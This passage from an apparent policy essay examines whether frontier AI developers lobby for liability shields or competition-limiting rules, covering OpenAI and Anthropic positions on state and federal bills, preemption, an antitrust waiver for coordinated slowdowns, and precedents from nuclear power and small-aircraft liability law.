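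The word "blanket" allows for a narrower shield. A supporter of SB 3444 could say the bill was not a blanket safe harbor because it did not shield reckless developers or cover smaller accidents.

The blueprint would require large developers to evaluate their models for severe risks, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. But it could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. This is much weaker than the licensing Altman recommended in 2023.

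In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." The obvious targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require large developers to publish safety plans. Because state officials enforce these laws, preempting them would not by itself take away anyone's right to sue for damages.

Victims could lose claims if courts read the phrase broadly. Munis reports that Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. If Rhode Island made developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, a developer could argue that the statute regulates frontier safety risks and that federal law therefore displaces it. After *Riegel*, it might try the same argument against an ordinary negligence claim. A sentence preserving state claims for damages would remove most of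 this doubt, but OpenAI's blueprint does not propose one.

OpenAI nevertheless became friendlier to the state laws themselves. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with moving the country toward a common baseline.

In September, OpenAI endorsed the outside verification in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Neither outside verification nor a capability limit reduces a developer's liability to people it injures.

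### Anthropic before the September dispute

Anthropic once took a position close to Sacks's. In July 2024 it asked California legislators to remove most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before harm occurred, and to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described this as waffling. That criticism is fair with respect to regulation, but a company trying to escape lawsuits would be unlikely to ask a legislature to rely more on lawsuits.

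In June 2025, Anthropic CEO Amodei argued publicly against the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). In April 2026, Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

Anthropic supported a competing Illinois bill, SB 3261. The bill would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic restricts its consumer app to adults, so it had less to lose from the bill than OpenAI did. Still, its support for new liability in its own industry is strong evidence against Bessent's claim as it applies to Anthropic.

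Amodei went further in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to airplanes and recommends rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The essay's section on regulation does not mention liability.

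In its legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with a federal safety regime should not itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This standard would rule out SB 3444, Ball's safe harbor, and even the mild presumption of reasonable care in California's amended SB 813.

The framework would also limit preemption. Congress would displace state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states and would not treat the law as preempting common-law claims. If Congress adopted that language, a company would find it very hard to use *Riegel* to defeat an injured person's claim.

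The proposed duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 computational operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a report on their risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

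These documents don't prove that Anthropic would welcome a lawsuit. A company can easily be generous in a policy paper that no legislator has yet turned into a bill, and Anthropic's first attempt at a bill was less generous.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

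Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kind the bill covers would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's controls. A model that seemed likely to cause $900 million in damage and injure nobody could stay on the market. SB 3444 uses similar thresholds, but to determine when a developer escapes liability.

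Even above the thresholds, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

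Other critics focused on the evaluators. The draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In its June framework, Anthropic had warned about companies seeking out lenient evaluators and suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it.

The preemption language matters most for liability. Like the FRONTIER Act at the time, the draft would displace state laws on frontier AI but leave child safety laws and some others in place. Hashim reports that it was also written to stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make court orders restricting the development of frontier models harder to get than they are now.

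The draft would have shielded developers from orders to stop, but not from having to pay damages. If an agent destroyed a water company's equipment, the company would mainly want money, and a ban on suspending models would not by itself prevent it from collecting. But the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November want a California court to stop the development of new models, and that part of their case would probably have failed immediately if the draft had been law.

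This is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which said preemption should leave state claims alone, or with Anthropic's condition that Congress preempt state laws only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the critics within days, conceding that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promising a revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him explaining that the draft put existing ideas into legislative language for a few offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino also said that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into a bill.

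Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI closely, objected that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, even if it would prefer something stronger. His argument is persuasive because legislators often start from the text they have, and a weak draft from the company best known for safety would make a stronger bill look extreme. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the anger among safety advocates. They complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, which is different from Bessent's complaint that the labs don't want to pay for damage.

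In November, Amodei published a further outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- The models would undergo tests and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Limits on speed would keep AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors.
- Companies would pace the development of the most capable models.

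All five would restrict developers, and none is a request for legal protection. A bill based on them could still include a shield in its preemption clause, as the October draft showed.

### Google, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz

TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reports that Google, like OpenAI, asked the White House for preemption in 2025. Just Security lists preemption among the main themes of the submissions it compared.

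Google also addressed liability in its submission, arguing that a model's developer often has little ability to see or control how others use the model and should not be responsible for their misuse. The argument has the same weakness as Ball's comparison with telephones, since Google can monitor the use of any model it runs itself.

Meta has reason to want a similar rule, because it has released open-weight models that it cannot withdraw. Like Google, it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what others did with their models. Yet in September 2026, Zuckerberg cited liability as a reason developers would be careful. The two positions are compatible if he meant liability for Meta's own products, but then his claim is much less reassuring about open-weight models.

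Both companies belong to NetChoice, a trade group that has resisted mandatory audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice's objection that the audits and data-sharing rules in Obernolte and Trahan's bill could expose trade secrets and private records. Under the bill, a developer that failed to report a hazard found by a verification organization would face a penalty of $1 million per violation.

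Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. He preferred a single federal standard. His position is weak evidence about liability, because someone injured by a model would normally sue the company that trained or deployed it rather than the chipmaker.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI companies, set out a more developed position in a legislative roadmap published in December 2025. It argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models mostly alone. States could continue to enforce general laws against harmful conduct, but Congress would preempt their rules on how companies build models. The proposal would place most of the legal risk on the people and businesses that use AI, though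 it would not give developers immunity. Like the White House's recommendation on AI development, it would leave design-defect claims in doubt.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic sharply increased their lobbying spending from 2023 to 2024. OpenAI's rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024.

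Campaign spending soon became much larger:

- In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a new network of political groups, Leading the Future, had commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave as an individual.
- In September 2025, Axios reported that Meta was putting tens of millions of dollars into its own group, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.
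- In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

The money has sometimes gone to opposite sides of the same race. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. A group partly funded by Anthropic then backed him.

These figures show that the companies disagree about regulation and care a great deal about it, but not that any of them wants to escape lawsuits. A lobbying disclosure lists subjects and bills but not the reasons for a company's position, and one total may cover copyright, chip exports and data centers as well as safety. Even the campaign against Bores is ambiguous evidence, since the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue. Opposing the act suggests that a company dislikes regulation, but the company might still be willing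 to pay for harm it caused.

Anthropic's donation is also weak evidence of its motives. A company might support candidates who favor safety rules because it sincerely fears a catastrophe or because it expects the rules to burden its rivals. The texts of the bills each company supports are better evidence, because they would determine what an injured person could recover.

### The White House accord

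Two weeks after Bessent's testimony, the administration accepted some of what the companies had proposed. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In his November essay, Amodei says the accord encourages industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

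The accord could not have given the companies immunity from state lawsuits, because preempting state law requires an act of Congress. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its 2025 submission. The companies therefore accepted new duties without getting the liability exemption that Bessent said they were asking for.

Signing the accord may even have increased the companies' legal risk. If a company publicly promises to hire an auditor and doesn't, a state can accuse it of misleading consumers, as California has accused OpenAI of doing with its safety claims. As in Illinois, the audits could also become evidence in court. A company with a poor audit might fix the problem, or it might leave the accord, since the commitments are voluntary.

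### How Bessent's claim holds up

The companies have mostly answered broader accusations than Bessent's. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had promoted regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture for doing so. Altman told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to change how companies work and not to have governments put guardrails around AI. That interview appeared on the day Bessent testified, so it was not a reply to him. Anthropic's best reply is a sentence it published in June, three months before the accusation, in which it rejected immunity for developers that comply with federal rules.

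OpenAI asked for liability protections in 2025 and supported an actual shield in April 2026. It later opposed blanket safe harbors, which is an improvement, but it did not say which narrower protections it would accept. Bessent was therefore right that a leading lab had sought to limit its liability, but wrong to attribute the request to the labs in general. Amodei's slowdown plan is poor evidence of such a request.

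His administration had also been more receptive to such requests than he implied. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) lists liability protections among the subjects of the legislative framework the White House sent to Congress in March. The framework's recommendation against penalizing developers for other people's misuse resembles Google's request from the year before.

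Most of these companies now want some form of federal preemption, and the wording of the preemption clause will reveal more about their intentions than their speeches do. A company that wants uniform safety rules loses nothing if the law also preserves claims for damages, so a company that resists preserving those claims is asking for a liability shield, even if it calls the bill something else.

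| Date | Company | Request or position | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | License the most capable models | None |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Liability protections for companies in a voluntary partnership | Reduces it, by an unclear amount |
| March 2025 | Google | No developer responsibility for others' misuse | Reduces it |
| December 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Regulate harmful uses and preempt state rules on development | Shifts much of it to users |
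| April 2026 | OpenAI | Support for SB 3444 | Removes it for many of the largest disasters |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Support for SB 3261 | Increases it for harm to children |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Audits, federal evaluations and preemption | Depends on the preemption clause |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with no immunity for compliance | Preserves it |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Antitrust waiver for safety discussions | None |
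| October 2026 | Anthropic | Draft bill limiting when governments and courts can block a model | Limits court orders, with the effect on damages depending on the revised wording |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Five principles for legislation | None in the principles themselves |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Agreed limits on AI capabilities | None |

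## Whether safety rules would protect large developers from competition

A safety rule can protect a developer from competitors without protecting it from lawsuits. If a state made every AI developer pay $5 million a year for an audit, an injured person could still sue any of them, but a small company might not survive the expense. Critics of the pacing plan often accused it of protecting large developers from both competition and liability, but the evidence for the two accusations is different.

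### Why a company might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings five companies $20 million each. Hardly any customer will write to a senator over a dollar, but each company will spend millions on lobbying. Stigler's evidence included truck weight limits in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter in states where trucks threatened the railroads more.

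A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 1% for one that earns $500 million. If the smaller developer raises its prices or leaves the market, the larger one may gain more than it spent on the audit.

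Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained in the same year why such rules also attract sincere support. In his example, Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. Bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, one company can have both motives, since an executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also run a business that would gain from the rules meant to prevent it.

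### The accusation against Anthropic

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. A month later, the consultant Eric Miller made that accusation in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared the proposal to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to get through. He wrote that Anthropic, unlike a ten-person start-up, can pay people to understand complicated rules.

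The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more worried about the combination of regulation and an antitrust waiver. At Georgetown University on September 15, he said that companies asking for both wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The combination is more dangerous than either part alone. Companies that agree to compete less will lose customers if new rivals can enter easily, and rules that keep rivals out still leave customers some protection if the existing companies compete with each other. Customers may lose that protection if companies get both the rules and the waiver.

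Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, also objected. Cohere has reason to worry about standards that its largest competitors negotiate among themselves, but it also has a commercial interest in avoiding the cost of complying with them.

Eric Miller's complaint about restricting open-weight models is harder to answer. He argued that restrictions would force businesses to buy access from companies like Anthropic, and he quoted Amodei's warning to senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path." Amodei's June proposal to let the government reverse a release would be hardest on open-weight developers, because they cannot withdraw their models. These developers also offer a cheap alternative to Anthropic's models. But being unable to recall a dangerous model is a real safety problem, so the rule could be both justified and profitable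 for Anthropic.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but thinks that AI companies should not police themselves. He points out that supervisors inside a bank have influence because the law puts them there and the government can impose severe fines. Evaluators invited by an AI company would have neither advantage. If they earned far less than the engineers beside them, they might soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

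He also accuses Amodei of wanting the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give the company an advantage over rivals that don't. The two criticisms partly conflict, because a check too weak to restrain Anthropic is unlikely to burden its rivals much. But both support his main conclusion that governments should write and enforce the rules. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, agrees at least about self-regulation, which she called a "proven failure" in big technology companies, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

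### What the antitrust waiver would cover

Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety between frontier developers, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. The waiver he described would cover only certain safety conversations.

The request seems to have grown far beyond conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration shares Ferguson's suspicion, as its phrase "moat-digging" shows.

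Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that the companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the legal risk depends on the way developers arrange a pause:

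| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one developer's failed test can still stop another's work |
| The developers agree with each other to pause | High, because a court may treat the pause as an illegal limit on output |
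| A statute requires the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead notes that the third arrangement, a pause, works better if developers commit to it, verify it and punish anyone who cheats, but those features also prove that they made an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. It held that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is unsafe.

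On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. This makes legal sense if OpenAI slows only its own work. But Lehane said the next day that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The antitrust risk is small if the companies share research on how to monitor agents, but large if they agree on when to release models.

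Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance, and it cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake. Their case is difficult because several executives can praise the same idea without committing their companies to it.

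Existing law allows a good deal of cooperation. Under a 1984 statute, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government of a venture face only single damages instead of the usual triple. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. They may lobby together for rules that hurt their rivals. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from campaigning together for laws against truckers. So AI companies can jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown, although they may not legally be able to agree on one themselves.

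In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks AI companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed one, though many wanted antitrust agencies to issue guidance. One said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. An American waiver would also not help in Europe, where the companies have nobody to ask for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

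Guidance could therefore satisfy most of Amodei's narrow request. A real agreement to slow down is different, and a statutory limit would be safer than a waiver because the government, not the companies, would set the limit. The kind of limit also affects whether rivals can catch up. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a rival's scores 80. If no developer may improve by more than 10 points a year, the rival can never catch up with a leader that uses its full allowance. If no developer may exceed 110 without proving that its safeguards work, the rival can close the gap. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which would appeal more to the leader than to everyone else.

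### Who the state laws burden

The main reply to Eric Miller is that the frontier laws passed so far exempt his ten-person start-up. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report by the think tank AEI, compares the three state laws. All three impose their main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Yearly outside audit? |
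|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire independent auditors | Yes |

Under California's law, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations but falls below the law's revenue threshold must still publish a simpler report on the model and disclose serious incidents. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has neither obligation.

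For companies above the threshold, complying costs little compared with training. If it cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of the cost of a single $100 million training run and 0.5% of a $1 billion one. A new company with enough money for the chips can also afford to publish a safety framework. Ferguson himself had said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the bigger competitive risks lay in chips, power and construction, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports.

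A sharp threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. But an AI company is less likely to turn away customers to save 1% of its revenue. The revenue test has a more serious safety flaw, which is that a new developer could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very capable model and owe few of these duties because it had not yet sold much. Anthropic's June framework would close this gap by also covering developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That is sensible for safety, but it would also burden the kind of newcomer that might challenge Anthropic.

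Anthropic backed all three state laws, according to The Decoder, and they apply to Anthropic too. Its strongest competitors are also large enough to comply easily, so the laws give it little advantage over them. Still, as Karpf suggests, a company gives up little by supporting a rule that matches what it already does. A company's support for a government power that could stop its own products is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic proposed such a power in June, though its October draft bill would have made the power much harder to use.

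Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," a reference to the offices that issue American driver's licenses. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This doesn't answer the accusation, because an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing in May 2018, shows that a rule with a public purpose can help the largest companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites before and after that date. They recorded which outside companies, such as advertising and analytics services, each site used for visitors from the EU.

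A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer of these services. They were more likely to drop small providers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained much of the additional share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it persisted among advertising services, which regulators watched most closely. The study mainly compares the same websites before and after the law, so other events could explain some of the change, though probably not such a sudden drop.

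Small companies also left the market for mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave and roughly halved the number of new apps.

These numbers don't apply directly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers small companies too, whereas the state AI laws exempt companies below $500 million in revenue from their main duties. The GDPR also affected markets with thousands of small suppliers, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The results are a much better warning about a law that would require every developer to pass an audit.

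Safety rules could still favor large developers even if small ones are exempt. A website can be liable under the GDPR for how its suppliers handle data, which gave websites a reason to prefer well-known suppliers. Similarly, a bank choosing an AI model might prefer a developer with an audit report that Illinois required, and an exempt competitor would then have to buy an audit or lose the sale. Customers, rather than the statute, would impose this cost, and it could be worth paying if the audit revealed real differences in safety.

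### Why motive does not settle the question

The motives of whoever proposes a safety rule don't affect whether it benefits society. Suppose a rule costs developers $5 million a year and prevents $8 million a year in expected harm, so society gains $3 million a year. If the rule also drives out competitors, and society loses $4 million a year in innovation as a result, the rule does more harm than good. Legislators have to estimate these amounts to judge the rule.

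The motive still helps in deciding what to check. A company knows its own costs much better than a legislator, and can hide an advantage in a technical definition. For this reason, the provision in Anthropic's October draft that let evaluators certify themselves deserved suspicion, and so would any requirement that only a closed model could meet.

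## What liability limits did in nuclear power, aviation, vaccines and internet services

Congress has limited liability for nuclear power, small aircraft, vaccines and internet services, all industries that warned it about ruinous lawsuits. These limits are decades old, so their effects are easier to judge than those of a shield for AI. People hurt by a reactor or a vaccine lost part of their right to sue but gained a reliable source of compensation, while those hurt by an old aircraft or an internet post gained no such fund.

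### Nuclear power

Congress first let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, but American insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. A utility would have risked its whole business on one plant, and a supplier such as General Electric would have taken a similar risk for one sale. Power companies and suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

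The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million, and the federal government would pay the other $500 million. Congress expected the arrangement to last ten years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently in 2024. That extension lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep covering new reactors until the end of 2065.

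Over time, Congress moved the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1975 it made the owners of all large reactors promise to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident anywhere in the country. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the promises were worth $400 million. Private insurance had meanwhile grown to $160 million, and together they covered the full $560 million without the government. Congress has since raised the contributions, and the cap rises with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures:

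| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on the second layer | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The law also made it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to claim compensation. The plant operator's cover pays even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. Since 1966, victims of a severe release of radiation have had to prove only that they were injured, that the radiation caused the injury, and how much they lost. In effect, Congress gave them strict liability with a cap. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because it considered this arrangement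 a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits.

The system worked well in its largest test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which the first layer easily covered. No American accident has reached the second layer.

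A much larger accident could exhaust both layers. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which released radiation from three Japanese reactors, did more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Victims might also have to wait, because owners need to pay only $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

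The cap on reactor owners' liability is a subsidy because they don't have to insure against damage above it. Economists disagree about the size of the subsidy. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for cover below the cap, and estimated the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation, which reduced the estimate about tenfold.

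Heyes then disowned both numbers in an article for Regulation (2002). The method depends on insurers knowing the true odds of a disaster and setting premiums accordingly, and Heyes wrote that insurers are as ignorant of those odds as everyone else.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) relied on engineering studies of accident risk instead. It put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The calculation is hard to follow because the paper describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which would add only $15,000 a year to the expected damage. Either more frequent accidents account for the rest of the $600,000, or the estimate contains a mistake.

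Nobody has measured how the cap affected safety. In theory, liability under the act has very little influence on a reactor's owner. If a company with one reactor caused a $16.3 billion accident, its insurer would pay the first $500 million. The company would then contribute about $166 million, or around 1% of the damage, which is the same amount owed for every other reactor.

Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a very expensive plant, and cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million. Because owners share the bill for an accident, each also has a reason to worry about the others' safety, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own inspection body. But most of the responsibility for preventing a catastrophe falls on the NRC, which can refuse a license or shut a plant down. Heyes doubted that regulators could prevent one alone. He cited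 the economist Ralph Winter's testimony in a Canadian court case about a similar cap. Winter said an internal memo showed that Ontario Hydro, a power company, had discretion over safety and looked for alternatives to spending more on it.

The act treats the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites differently. The government pays all of their liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can also fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for doing so knowingly and willfully. The government therefore compensates victims itself and uses fines and criminal penalties, rather than lawsuits, to make contractors careful.

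### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 but 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. General aviation means all civil flying except by commercial airlines. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Small planes can fly for decades, and a company could be liable for an accident in any plane it had ever built. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

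Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (1994) ended most accident claims against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. It applies to planes with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying a scheduled service. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The act overrides state law, but it preserves claims in four situations:

- The victim was not aboard the aircraft.
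- The victim was aboard to receive emergency treatment.
- The manufacturer gave a written warranty.
- The manufacturer knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or hid required safety information from it, and this contributed to the harm.

The act gave owners and pilots no compensation fund, but their associations lobbied hard for it because they feared that companies would stop making small planes altogether.

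Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000 but were still far below the 1978 figure. The average price of a new piston aircraft still rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Experts consulted by GAO considered the act the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing, followed by a strong economy and a new form of shared ownership for business aircraft.

The act also gave economists an unusually good way to study how liability affects customers. A change in liability normally affects manufacturers and customers at the same time, so it is hard to tell whose behavior changed a product's safety. But a plane that turned 18 in 1996 had left the factory in 1978, and its manufacturer could no longer change the design. If such planes had fewer accidents once their owners lost the right to sue, the most likely explanation was that owners and pilots had become more careful.

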